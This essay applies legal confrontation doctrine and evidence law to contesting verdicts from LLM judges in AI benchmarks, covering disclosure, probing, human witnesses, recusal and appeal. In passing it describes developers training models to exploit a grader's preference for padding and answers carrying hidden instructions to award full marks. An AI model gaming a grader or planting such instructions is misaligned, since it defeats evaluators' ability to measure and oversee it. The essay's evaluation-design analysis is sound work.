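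Scalia's practical argument against *Roberts* applies to LLM judges better than his holding does. He objected that trial judges could pick whatever facts made a statement look reliable. A measured error rate improves on that, provided the test is fixed in advance and the people who gain from a good result do not control it. DNA software gives some reason for caution. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology observed in 2016 that the software's developers had carried out most of the studies evaluating it. An evaluator is in a similar position if it chooses the test items, decides what counts as agreement with human graders and reports that its LLM judge agrees with them 92% of the time.

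The evaluator can answer much of this objection by publishing the test items and pass mark before the disputed run and letting the developer repeat the test with the same model and prompt. That leaves the last condition of Rule 702, that someone applied the method reliably in this case. Perlin's validation studies could not show that the right sample had gone into the machine, and an LLM judge's test record likewise cannot show whether the evaluator gave the judge the right reference answer for the disputed item.

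## The view that the machine itself can be questioned

Courts can accept two methods that give opposite answers about the same sample. In 2011 someone strangled a twelve-year-old boy in Potsdam, New York. Police suspected Nick Hillary, a former college soccer coach who had dated the boy's mother, but analysts could not tell whether his DNA was in a mixture from under the boy's fingernail. Mark Perlin ran the data through the program TrueAllele and reported in 2014 that it gave no statistical support for a match. A new district attorney then had the data analysed with a rival program, STRmix, which gave a likelihood ratio of 300,000 pointing to Hillary. Courts in many places had accepted both programs. The trial court excluded the STRmix result in 2016 because the state laboratory that generated the raw data had not done the validation studies New York required, and Hillary was acquitted.

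Roth uses the Hillary case in *Machine Testimony* to argue that a jury cannot learn from ordinary reliability hearings which of two such programs to believe. Validation studies often use cleaner samples than real casework does, and prosecutors tend to turn to software for samples too degraded or mixed for a human analyst. In her view, some machines are "witnesses" in the constitutional sense, and confrontation requires that the accused be able to test how a particular machine reached a particular result.

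### Machines as witnesses

Roth starts by asking whether a jury has to believe the machine. Jurors can look at a bloodstained knife and draw their own conclusions, but a breath meter's reading is a claim about somebody's blood, and they cannot tell from the printout whether it is true. She calls this kind of evidence credibility-dependent.

Some machine evidence is not credibility-dependent. An email system only passes on what a person wrote. A laser that helps an examiner find fingerprints is a tool, and the examiner makes the observation. A printout may also serve only to prove that the printer had ink. The classification depends on how a party uses the output, not on how complicated the machine is, so the same language model could be classified either way. It is a tool if it highlights passages for a human grader, but its verdict is credibility-dependent if an evaluator reports it as evidence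 that an answer was wrong.

Roth sorts the credibility-dependent evidence into photographs and film, basic scientific instruments, computerised business records, gadgets and software made for litigation, and other complex algorithms, including AI. A thermometer needs little scrutiny because it is simple, its workings are visible and nobody built it for a lawsuit, but software made for litigation needs more. In a 1976 dissent that Roth quotes, Judge Van Graafeiland declined to treat a computer's output as "the equivalent of Holy Writ". He thought that when someone had programmed a computer for a lawsuit, the other side should be able to test its inputs, program and outputs before trial. An LLM judge belongs with the complex algorithms, but when an evaluator sets one up for an audit, it also has the main risk of litigation software, because the evaluator knows what the result is for.

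A common reply is that the programmer is the real witness, which is roughly how the intermediate court in *Wakefield* treated Perlin. Roth disagrees because a programmer has not observed the event and often cannot predict what a complex program will do. An expert witness owes much of her opinion to the person who supervised her doctorate, but no court makes the supervisor testify in her place. A jury may sometimes need to hear from the programmer, but Roth does not regard that as questioning the source of the claim. She is also wary of expert witnesses who merely repeat what a machine reported, because their testimony can create "a veneer of scrutiny" while the machine goes largely unexamined.

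Roth's constitutional argument relies on the history behind the Confrontation Clause. Justices of the peace took statements in private that looked formal and impressive but were often incomplete and slanted by the questions asked. Roth thinks proprietary software gives prosecutors the same advantage. By her account, the district attorney in the Hillary case shopped around until she found a program that would include the suspect.

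*Crawford* defines testimony as a solemn declaration made to establish a fact, which is an obvious difficulty for this view because a machine has no purpose of its own and no sense of how serious an accusation is. Roth answers that what matters is the state's purpose in using the machine in place of a human witness. Lower courts have routinely rejected such arguments, and she acknowledges that reformers might do better to seek ordinary legislation.

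Roth also has to show that a machine can be confronted. In *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court let child victims testify by one-way closed-circuit television, and described the Clause's central concern as reliability secured through "rigorous testing". In *Jencks v. United States* (1957), it made prosecutors hand over their witnesses' earlier statements so that the defence could judge for itself how useful they were. Roth finds in these cases a right to "meaningful impeachment" (impeachment means attacking a witness's credibility). This reading of current law is strained, because *Crawford* names cross-examination as the required test. Her argument is more persuasive as an account of what someone facing a machine's output needs. A developer can rely on it in that form, since developers have no rights under the Clause anyway.

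### Roth's proposed safeguards

Roth thinks machine evidence is often better than the human evidence it replaces, and she does not want a rule excluding it. Her safeguards are meant to give a jury more information about machine evidence.

Some of them apply before anyone uses the machine. An expert who read the source code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath meter used in New Jersey, documented 19,500 errors, nine of which he believed could affect a reading. He could not say with reasonable certainty that any had done so, and the state's highest court admitted the results but ordered changes to the software. Roth would require software used in litigation to meet industry standards for design and testing. She would also take certain choices away from its makers, such as how uncertain a DNA result must be before the program reports it as inconclusive. The pass mark in a grading rubric is a similar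 choice, which an evaluator could leave to an outside committee.

Before trial, Roth would let the other side run the machine with different inputs and assumptions, and see its source code if necessary. She would also extend *Jencks* to a machine's earlier outputs. If someone photographs an accident from several angles and brings the most helpful picture to court, the other side should get the rest. Similarly, prosecutors might have to disclose every run of a DNA program on a sample, including runs under other settings.

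At trial, she would allow a party to impeach a machine with its inconsistent outputs or with evidence that its makers were biased. With IBM's Watson in mind, she also suggested that courts might one day want systems that can answer questions to be cross-examined or deposed. An oath would add nothing, but questions could clear up an ambiguous answer, pose a hypothetical or press the system on an inconsistency. Today's language models are far closer to such a system than Watson was in 2017.

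Her last group of safeguards includes requiring corroboration, for example from another machine. Such a rule would have ended the Hillary prosecution before trial, because the two programs disagreed. An evaluator could likewise refuse to report a fail unless two LLM judges agreed on it. That would catch errors that only one model makes, but would do little about a shared preference for long answers.

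### Welton's substitutes for cross-examination

Courts often say that confronting a machine is impossible. In 2019 Pennsylvania prosecutors used a report from ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire with microphones and machine learning, to show where and when Angelo Weeden had fired a gun. An appeals court rejected his confrontation claim, partly because a computer had generated the report automatically and nobody could cross-examine its author. In an earlier decision, a federal court had asked how anyone could cross-examine a gas chromatograph.

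Welton (2024), in *Meaningful Machine Confrontation*, assumes that the right exists and asks what would satisfy it. He discusses four substitutes for cross-examination: disclosure of source code, wider discovery before trial, access to the machine so that the defence can "tinker" with it, and live testimony from its operators or programmers. Weeden, for instance, could have obtained ShotSpotter's error rates. One Massachusetts police station had reported that the system worked less than half the time.

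Welton's main contribution is to match the substitute to the machine's design. Source code is valuable when programmers have written out a program's rules, but much less useful for a trained model, because the code shows how the training worked and leaves out most of what the model learned. For trained models he generally prefers discovery and tinkering. Where people exercise judgement in using a machine, he would put them on the stand. An LLM judge is a trained model whose use involves human choices, so each substitute has some value.

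| Welton's substitute | Equivalent for an LLM judge | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source-code disclosure | The script that assembles the prompt and extracts the verdict | Clerical bugs, such as a reply the script misread |
| Wider discovery | Error rates by type of item, earlier rubrics, discarded runs | Known weak spots and selective reporting |
| Access to the machine | Running altered answers through the same judge and prompt | Which features of an answer change the verdict |
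| Live testimony | Questioning whoever wrote the rubric and set the pass mark | The reasons for those choices |

The approach also answers a pessimistic argument about AI evidence. In the late 2000s, judges in several American states threw out drink-driving convictions because CMI, the maker of the Intoxilyzer breath meter, would not produce the device's source code. A 2024 blog post, *Breathalyzer source code cases provide a precedent for LLM-generated evidence*, predicts that defendants will make similar demands about language models and argues that these will be impossible to meet, because nobody can explain exactly how a model arrived at an output. That is a good reason not to make an explanation the test, but an evaluator can still hand over its records and let someone else run the model.

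### Four ways to probe a verdict

Suppose an LLM judge fails an answer about whether two medicines are safe to take together, on the ground that the answer never told the user to speak to a pharmacist. The developer thinks the answer did. The developer might use four kinds of probe.

The developer could put the item and the verdict back into the model's prompt and ask for reasons, such as which part of the rubric the answer failed or what would have earned a pass. Of the ways to question the model, this looks most like ordinary cross-examination. Its value depends on faithfulness, meaning how far the stated reasons match the factors that produced the verdict.

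The developer could argue with the judge by pointing to the sentence that mentions a pharmacist and asking for a new verdict. If the judge had overlooked that sentence, changing the verdict would correct the error. But a model that gives way to any confident objection would also change a correct verdict, so a change of verdict after an argument proves little by itself.

The developer can also change the input slightly and run the LLM judge again from the start. They might move the sentence about the pharmacist to the top of the answer, cut an irrelevant paragraph, or swap the order of two answers in a pairwise comparison. If the verdict changes although nothing relevant to the rubric has, the developer has evidence of a fault. Lawyers do something similar when they put hypotheticals to an expert, but the developer sees what the judge does with the altered facts and needn't trust its account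 of what it would do.

The remaining kind of probe is inspection of the logs and the model's internals. The logs are the stored prompts, replies and settings from the original run. They might show that the evaluator's script cut off the end of the answer before the judge received it, which would settle the dispute. Internals are the numbers the model computes while producing its reply, including its next-token probabilities. These can distinguish a "fail" to which the model gave a probability of 51% from one at 99%, though both look the same in a published table. Inspecting internals usually requires the cooperation of the company that runs the model.

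Questioning an LLM judge or arguing with it produces more text, which someone then has to decide whether to believe. Changing the judge's inputs and examining its logs produce evidence that a developer can use even if all the model's explanations are worthless. Roth's idea of impeachment fits these methods better than it fits a conversation with the judge.

### Why a model may be easier to question than a person

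Several leading confrontation cases, including *Crawford*, *Bullcoming* and *Smith*, arose because a witness did not testify at trial. An LLM judge remains available for questioning as long as its provider keeps that version running.

An LLM judge can also be asked the same question many times with no record of its earlier replies. A human witness asked a question for the twentieth time remembers what she said before and has good reason to repeat it. An evaluator can send the judge an identical prompt twenty times, each in a new session. If the judge fails an answer in thirteen runs and passes it in seven, the published "fail" depended partly on chance.

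The largest advantage is experimental control. The text that an LLM judge graded can be stored and used again, so a developer contesting a dozen failed answers could write ten altered versions of each and run every version twenty times, for 2,400 verdicts. Welton notes that some machines do not allow this, because their inputs exist only for a moment. A lie detector's subject, for example, cannot reproduce exactly the state he was in during the test.

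Welton cites a warning from computer scientists that testing cannot cover every possible input and does not explain why outputs differ. Testing a later version of the model also reveals little about a verdict from an earlier one. And someone has to check that each altered answer deserves the same mark as the original, because the verdict should change if the alteration makes the answer better or worse.

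### What the developer would need to see

Courts have already had to decide what a party must disclose after testing a language model and publishing selected results. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors alleged that OpenAI had trained its models on their books, and they attached to their complaint a set of prompts and outputs that included summaries of those books. OpenAI asked for the account settings and for the prompts and outputs that had not given the authors the results they wanted. The authors refused, relying on the rule that protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

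Maatman, Donoho and Spurlock, lawyers at the firm Duane Morris, report that in June 2024 Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors suing OpenAI to produce the settings and all of their test results from before the suit, including the negative ones. He regarded the results as closer to bare facts than to a lawyer's private work, and held that the authors had in any case given up protection by putting so many of them in the complaint. The authors also argued that OpenAI could query its own model, but Illman replied that the company could not replicate the results without the settings and the exact wording of the prompts. A district judge later narrowed the order, but Illman's point about replication concerns how language models work, so it holds whatever the law says about lawyers' papers. A developer likewise needs the settings and prompts to check a grader's verdict, even if the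 grader is a public model that anyone can try.

The same dispute has come up in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI. In March 2026, OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind an exhibit that showed ChatGPT copying the newspaper's articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). It also asked to depose the consultant who had worked on the exhibit. In both cases, OpenAI is much like a developer whose model received a bad grade, because someone else tested its model and published the damaging results.

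To test an LLM judge's verdict properly, a developer would need:

- The exact prompt, including the rubric, any reference answer, and the graded answer as the judge received it.
- The precise version of the model, because providers update models and sometimes keep the same name.
- The settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token.
- The raw replies, with the rationales, and the script that turned them into scores.
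- Every run, including the ones the evaluator did not report, along with any earlier rubrics and pass marks.

Evaluators are most likely to resist the last item, and it may matter most. Suppose an evaluator tries five wordings of a rubric, and a model scores 74%, 79%, 80%, 81% and 82% under them. A report that gives only the 74% would contain no false statement, and questioning the judge about individual answers would not expose the omission. Welton makes a similar point about operators who adjust a machine's input until they get the output they want. He thinks systems that leave so much to the operator should always come with their earlier results. He cites a New York case in which prosecutors disclosed the top 13 possible matches from a facial recognition search and withheld the other 230.

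### The risk of tuning to the grader

A criminal trial concerns past events, which cross-examining a witness cannot change. A developer, however, will go on to build another model, and the evaluator may well want to grade it with the same judge. If the developer can probe that judge freely, it can learn what raises its scores. It might find that padding an answer adds half a point, then train its next model to pad, which would raise the score without improving the answers. With enough queries, the developer could train a model directly to maximize the judge's scores, without first working out what raises them. Disclosing the test items and reference answers carries a separate danger, because the developer can train on them, which makes the test worthless for its future models.

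A developer could also contest only the fails. Suppose 5% of verdicts change each time the evaluator re-runs the judge on the model that passed 410 of 500 items. Re-running only the 90 fails would turn four or five of them into passes. Re-running the 410 passes would turn about 20 into fails, but a developer has no reason to ask for that. The evaluator can address this by re-running a random sample of passes whenever it reopens the fails.

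The tuning problem is harder, but secrecy protects against it less than it seems to. Many evaluators use a widely available model as the judge, so a developer can guess at the rubric and practise against the same model without permission. Secrecy also doesn't help honest developers whose models are brief, because a grader that gives extra marks for padding is already misgrading those models.

One answer is to cap the number of queries. A pass-or-fail reply carries at most one bit of information, so a few hundred of them would not help much in training a model, although a few hundred written rationales might. But evidence of a bias is largely the same information a developer would need to exploit it. As a rule of thumb, detecting a difference δ between two averages takes about 16(σ/δ)² observations in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If scores have a standard deviation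 of two points and the suspected bias is half a point, the test needs about 256 long answers and 256 short ones. Comparing padded and unpadded versions of the same answer would take fewer. Even so, under a cap low enough to prevent all learning, a developer could contest single verdicts but could not prove a pattern.

Delaying disclosure offers better protection. The evaluator could freeze the model version and the verdicts, then disclose the record and hear challenges before publishing. By then the developer could not change the model under test. The Jencks Act, which Congress passed soon after the *Jencks* decision, similarly requires prosecutors to hand over a witness's earlier statements only after the witness has testified, partly to protect witnesses and discourage fishing expeditions. Disclosed items are no longer secret, so the evaluator must write new ones for the next round. It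 can reduce that work by disclosing only the items in dispute.

A neutral party could also do the probing. Welton leaves open who should run the modified inputs and when, but thinks courts can settle both questions. In grading, the developer could propose changes to the inputs, and an outside body could run the tests and report the results without revealing the secret items or the judge's full replies.

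Reviews of AI companies' safety reports show how an outsider can work from material that the public does not see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the AI company Anthropic's account of the risk of misaligned behaviour by its models. They wrote for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. They described their review as relatively lightweight. They had taken on the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and did not have the access to information that the announcement describes. Because they read a document and did not question a grader, their review is a closer model for disclosure than for probing.

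The terms of access affect how much readers can rely on such a review. Anthropic could have redacted that review or vetoed its publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, it promised an updated review if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions.

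A body that probed an LLM judge could work under the same terms, keeping the test items secret but stating whether its findings depended on anything it left out. The evaluator should have no veto over the result, because a developer has little reason to accept a neutral party's report if the evaluator could have suppressed an unfavourable one.

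## The view that a person must answer for the verdict

On another view of confrontation, an accuser should have to answer for the accusation. Even thorough testing of an LLM judge by a neutral body would not satisfy this view if no one at the evaluator had to defend the verdict. In *Human Confrontation* (2026), the law professor Ronald Coleman argues that prosecutors should not be allowed to use a machine's accusation at trial unless a person testifies for it. He would also give the defence the machine's code, but not as a substitute for a witness.

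### Why Coleman wants a human witness

Coleman imagines a homicide investigation carried out entirely by machines. Robots collect DNA at the scene, drones fly it to an automated laboratory, an AI system declares a match and a language model writes the report. When the defence objects, the prosecution asks whom the defendant could possibly confront.

Coleman first has to show that the Confrontation Clause covers such a report. He argues that a machine's report can be as formal, and as clearly meant for a prosecution, as the analysts' reports that courts already treat as testimonial. If the Clause did not cover machine reports, police could avoid cross-examination by automating the laboratory. The evidence rules define a statement as something a person makes, but Coleman answers that the Constitution overrides them. As a fallback, a court could treat the machine's statement as its designer's.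 Like Roth's, these arguments have had little success in the lower courts.

Coleman's more distinctive claim is that even a perfectly reliable machine would need a human witness. He bases this on dignity, by which he mainly means the inherent worth of each individual. He quotes the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who holds that dignity includes being entitled to give an account of oneself that others pay attention to. A witness who faces the defendant acknowledges him as a human being, and the defence can press that witness to repeat the accusation or disavow it. Examining source code gives the defendant neither that acknowledgement nor the chance to press an accuser. Coleman also cites another law professor, Tal Zarsky, who rejects the premise and calls the link between automation and lost dignity "an anachronistic notion".

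The dignity argument is little help to a developer, which is usually a company and is not facing prison. Coleman's points about responsibility are more useful. Someone who expects to defend a verdict in public has a reason to check it first. Coleman also predicts that a firm rule would lead designers to adopt what he calls "confrontation by design", building systems with better data on error rates and with people who can answer for them. Evaluators would have the same incentive if readers refused to rely on scores that nobody would defend.

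Coleman cites a survey experiment by Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin in which people saw algorithmic decisions as more legitimate when a human was involved, even if the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. He counts this as a benefit of human witnesses, but it also suggests that a credible spokesperson could win trust for a bad grader.

### Choosing the proximate witness

Coleman calls his proposal the proximate witness approach. The prosecution would have to produce the closest sufficient human witness, or several if one could not cover the whole process. He offers four principles for choosing:

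- Involvement is the part the person played in creating or operating the system, or in producing the evidence in this case.
- Knowledge covers how the system works, how the laboratory uses it and how often it makes mistakes.
- Representativeness is how much of the process the person can speak for. It stops someone who handled one small step from answering for a long chain of them.
- Responsibility points to the person who answers for the process, such as the head of the laboratory or whoever signs the report.

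Courts could give the principles different weights, set a default witness for each kind of evidence, or require at least one witness who satisfies all four. If no sufficient witness existed, the court would exclude the evidence. In the DNA example, Coleman suggests that an analyst with enough time and information, and the authority to overturn the finished report, might review it. The analyst would then reject the report or adopt it as the laboratory's own work, and approving it without a real review would not count.

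He also suggests ways to keep the cost down. Under a notice-and-demand statute, the prosecution announces that it will use a report, and need not produce a witness unless the defence objects in time. A laboratory could also automate its routine tests and, only if a defendant demands it, repeat a test with a witness present. Retesting on demand would suit automated grading well, since an evaluator can easily regrade a stored answer.

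### Who could answer for an LLM judge

At least four people might speak for a failed answer in an evaluation, and each knows something different.

| Possible witness | Could explain | Could not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the rubric | What each criterion means and why the pass mark is where it is | How the model applied the criteria |
| Engineer who ran the judge | The prompt, the settings, the model version and any discarded runs | Why the rubric requires what it does, or how the model was trained |
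| Employee of the judge model's maker | The model's training and known weaknesses | The rubric, the graded answer or the evaluator's choices |
| Reviewer who checked the verdict | Whether, in her own judgement, the answer meets the rubric | Why the model reached its verdict |

Under Coleman's principles, the model maker's employee has plenty of knowledge but almost no involvement. An evaluator also usually cannot make another company send an employee. The rubric's author and the engineer could together answer for most of the choices that people made. The reviewer is closest to the analyst in Coleman's DNA example, but many evaluations have no reviewer.

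The division of knowledge changes if the evaluator builds its own judge. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, built the judge for its AILuminate safety benchmark by combining several open safety models and fine-tuning them (training them further for the task). Its staff could explain the fine-tuning, though perhaps not how the original models were trained.

### The surrogate objection

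None of these people can say why the model gave a particular answer a failing grade. A critic could call them surrogate witnesses, like the laboratory colleagues whom the Supreme Court found inadequate in *Bullcoming* and *Smith v. Arizona*.

Coleman replies that a surrogate substitutes for a better human witness, whereas no human witness is better than a proximate one. He adds that the Clause guarantees an opportunity for effective cross-examination, not a perfect one. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a prison counsellor's earlier identification of his attacker even though a head injury had left the counsellor unable to remember seeing the man. Coleman reasons that if a witness with such a memory gap is good enough, so is one who cannot answer every question about a machine. The defence may even gain from making the witness admit ignorance in front of the jury.

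The first reply shows that the prosecution is not keeping a better witness away, but not that questioning the proximate witness would uncover a mistake. The comparison with *Owens* is also limited, because the counsellor's memory loss gave jurors a reason to doubt his identification in particular. An engineer who cannot say why the model failed answer 212 could not explain the other 499 verdicts either, so her ignorance doesn't help jurors tell the bad verdicts from the good ones. She would be most useful on the human choices, such as why the evaluator changed the pass mark halfway through.

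Courts have not yet settled whether testimony from a person who sponsors or explains a model would cure the confrontation problem. The New Hampshire litigator Harris (2026) calls it an open question in *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?*.

### Whether an LLM judge is a witness or a court

An LLM judge may be more like a court than a witness. A witness supplies facts that listeners lack, such as what happened behind a closed door, while a court applies a rule to material that both sides can examine. An LLM judge that fails an answer for not mentioning a pharmacist has no private knowledge of the answer. If the evaluator discloses the answer and the rubric, the developer or anyone else can read them and decide the point again.

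The comparison works less well for the public. Someone who reads that a model scored 82%, but sees none of the 500 answers, has to trust the evaluator. To that reader the score is testimony, even if each verdict behind it was more like a ruling. A developer therefore benefits most from an appeal, while the public needs someone to answer for the whole score.

American law protects decision-makers from most questions about their thinking. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), livestock agents challenged the maximum fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for the Kansas City stockyards. A lower court let their lawyers question him at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his subordinates. The Supreme Court held that he should not have had to answer, just as a judge cannot be questioned that way. The Court later allowed such questioning when challengers make a strong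 showing of bad faith.

Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b) does much the same for jurors. When someone challenges a verdict, a juror may not testify about what the jurors said in deliberations, what influenced a vote or how anyone reasoned. A juror may still testify that outside information improperly reached the jury, that someone improperly pressured a juror, or that the jury entered the wrong verdict on the form. In 2017, the Supreme Court added a fourth exception for clear statements of racial bias.

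The three written exceptions have close equivalents in automated grading. A judge with a search tool might find a news story about the model it is grading. An answer might contain a hidden instruction to award full marks. The evaluator's script might record a pass as a fail. Logs can reveal all of these without anyone questioning the judge about its reasoning.

The reasons for the bar apply less well to an LLM judge. Courts want to protect jurors from harassment, keep their discussions frank and let verdicts become final. A model needs no protection from harassment and will not become less frank for fear of later questioning. *Morgan* and Rule 606(b) therefore give an evaluator no good reason to refuse questions about its LLM judge. But they show that a legal system can do without access to a decision-maker's thinking if it has other checks, which for courts are mainly published reasons,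 recusal and appeal.

### Published reasons

An appeals court can overturn a ruling because the stated reasons are wrong, without knowing whether they were the trial judge's real reasons. Coleman quotes the law professor Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions require reasons because human decision-makers are inscrutable and prone to error. Strandburg does not expect them to describe their own thought processes accurately.

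A rationale from an LLM judge can be useful in the same way. If the rationale is that the answer never mentions a pharmacist, and the answer does, the evaluator should reconsider the verdict, whatever actually produced it. The evaluator could also adopt a rule like the one in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), under which a court may uphold certain agency decisions only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The evaluator could not then defend a disputed fail by finding a fault in the answer that the rationale left out.

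This check does not catch an LLM judge that marks an answer down for being brief and then writes a plausible rationale about the answer's content. Courts deal with hidden partiality mainly through recusal.

### Recusal

A federal judge must step aside when people might reasonably question her impartiality, including when she or a close relative is a party to the case. The equivalent rule for LLM judges is that none should grade a model from its own family. The evaluator would have to apply this rule automatically, because a developer has no reason to complain about a judge that favours its model.

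The rule is hard to follow when an evaluator ranks models from all the leading companies, since most of the strongest judges are related to one of the models being ranked. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *United States v. Will* (1980), a case about federal judges' pay, and decided it because every judge who could have heard it had the same interest. An evaluator could use a panel of LLM judges and ignore each one's verdicts on models related to it. But if one judge on the panel is stricter than the others, excluding its verdicts on some models would raise those models' scores.

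*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) includes a small check on self-grading. Three LLM judges rated explanations, written by 20 models, of why someone's request had been denied. The researchers measured how well each judge's ratings separated explanations that would help the person succeed next time from those that would not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Excluding the explanations a judge had written itself changed no result by more than 0.005. However, only about 140 of the 2,800 explanations each judge rated would have been its own, so excluding them could hardly have changed the result, and the check is weak evidence about how far a judge favours its own work.

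A larger problem in that experiment was that all three judges made the same mistake, so replacing one with another would not have helped. When asked whether an explanation's reasons were correct, they rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings identified the useful ones only slightly better than chance. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European human rights cases, likewise found that LLM judges agreed with one another far more than they did with trained human annotators. Recusal can remove a judge's bias towards related models, but it does not correct errors that most models share.

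### Appeal to a human panel

Human readers are more likely to catch those shared errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three language models took the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears disputes over public contracts. A committee of experienced members and judges graded their answers, as did another language model. The automated grader gave too much credit for style and length, and it sometimes rated fatally flawed answers as close to passing. The models in that study are more than a year old, so current graders may do better.

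Having a panel hear only appeals takes far less time than having people grade every answer. If three people each spend 20 minutes on an answer, reviewing a dozen contested fails takes 12 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 500 answers. The panel should grade each answer before seeing the LLM judge's verdict, because people tend to defer to automated decisions. But a panel that hears only developers' appeals would still miss the kind of error found in the Polish study, where the grader was too generous.

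At least one company already offers something like this. Topcoder's *AI-Only Review Mode Member Help Guide* describes programming contests in which an AI system reviews the entries and contestants can comment on its feedback. People called copilots then consider the comments and adjust scores where appropriate before the winners are announced.

### Dispute procedures at benchmark organisations

MLCommons runs one benchmark with a detailed procedure for disputing results and another with very little procedure. The first is MLPerf, which measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models and does not need an LLM judge. Under the rules for its v4.0 training round, companies submit their code and results and then inspect each other's before publication. They have a week to file objections, which must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. The other company responds,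 and a committee decides by consensus or by a vote of the companies that submitted results. If the committee upholds an objection, the company must fix the problem, withdraw the result or accept a move to a less restrictive category.

The committee has no recusal rule, so companies may vote on disputes about their own entries, on the theory that their competitors on the committee will balance them. The committee keeps its deliberations and specific decisions confidential, and the decisions set no precedent. Objections raised after publication get a more independent review. Any MLCommons member may raise one, and if it passes an initial screening, the organisation appoints an investigator with no conflict of interest. The investigator's report must include a response from the company concerned.

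AILuminate, which does use AI models as judges, offers much less. It tests chatbots on 12,000 hidden prompts per language and grades them by how often they give unsafe answers. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a developer cannot see which official items its system failed, and the judge is private. A developer with questions about an official score can write to a contact address. If the score differs significantly from the system's result on an equivalent practice test, MLCommons promises to help find out why.

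MLCommons acknowledges that its judge makes mistakes but says the large number of prompts limits their effect. That is true only of random errors. Most of the grades compare a system with reference models, so a judge that was equally harsh on every system would have a limited effect on them. A judge that was harsher on one system's style of answering could still lower that system's grade.

Developers can look for such a pattern in the practice tests, which show how individual prompts are classified. One of these tests uses the same private judge. But MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit developers from publishing practice results. AMTSO, which sets standards for testing anti-malware software, is more open. Its standards provide for several rounds of feedback during a test, and AMTSO must publish official comments from vendors that have formally joined the test.

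Some developers avoid having to contest a grade by keeping their systems out of the published results. On its page of French results, MLCommons lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA as missing because their providers either prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit the results. A developer that can withdraw a bad score has little need to appeal it, but the public then doesn't learn how its system scored.

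MLCommons could keep AILuminate's prompts secret and still use an independent investigator, as MLPerf does. The investigator could read the disputed items in confidence and report whether the judge had graded them correctly.

A right of reply can also favour developers with more time for it. In 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, let the companies rebut its first scores before publication. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies that prepare their own reports and engage more with the index score considerably higher. This may be partly because open companies are also more willing to take part. Companies can also earn points in this index by disclosing more during the exchange. In an appeal, however, nothing a developer adds should change the mark for an answer its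 model has already given.

### The European right to contest an automated decision

European data-protection law gives people a right resembling the one a developer wants. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

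A company whose model fails a benchmark cannot use Article 22, however large the company's loss. The regulation protects living people and their personal data, and a benchmark score describes software.

The law is less clear for someone who builds a model alone and enters it in a contest. The European Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. A score for a named person's entry might be personal data too. That person would still have to show that no human played a meaningful part in the decision and that losing affected them about as seriously as a legal decision would.

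## Whether an LLM judge's stated reasons explain its verdict

Questioning a witness helps when her answers bear on how she arrived at her statement. If an eyewitness recognised a driver by his beard, a lawyer can ask how dark the street was, or prove that the driver was clean-shaven that week. Either point weakens the identification because she relied on the beard to make it. The same approach works on an LLM judge only if its verdict similarly depends on the reasons it gives.

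Researchers call this connection between stated reasons and real causes "faithfulness." Much of the evidence on faithfulness concerns language models in general, but a few 2026 studies test models working as judges.

### Why a good reason may not be the real one

Suppose an LLM judge fails an answer about two medicines and writes that the answer omits a warning about drowsiness. The rubric requires the warning, and the answer does omit it. But suppose the judge would also have failed the answer with a one-line warning added, and would have passed it with two paragraphs of padding and no warning. Then the answer's length produced the verdict, and the rationale is unfaithful because it cites the missing warning instead. The rationale is still plausible, because a reader would accept it, and correct, because the answer lacks a required warning. It may even be consistent with all the model's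 replies to follow-up questions.

A faithful rationale can also be a bad one. If the judge had written that it failed the answer for being short, it would have accurately described the cause, but the rubric does not allow that reason. This rationale would help the developer more than any other, because it would be grounds for overturning the verdict.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often LLM judges gave a good reason for a correct verdict. Seven judges each chose between two answers, one of which contained a planted error, and wrote a short rationale. When a judge chose correctly, another model checked whether the rationale identified the relevant error. On a set of 245 difficult items, the share of correct verdicts whose rationale did so ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The ranking means little, since the confidence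 interval for the Gemini figure alone runs from 11% to 78%. But LLM judges evidently reach some correct verdicts with poor reasons, so a developer who refutes a rationale has not shown that the verdict is wrong. A rationale that passes this test also may not explain why the judge chose the answer. A judge might choose an answer for its polish and still name the other answer's error in its rationale.

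### Earlier work on unfaithful explanations

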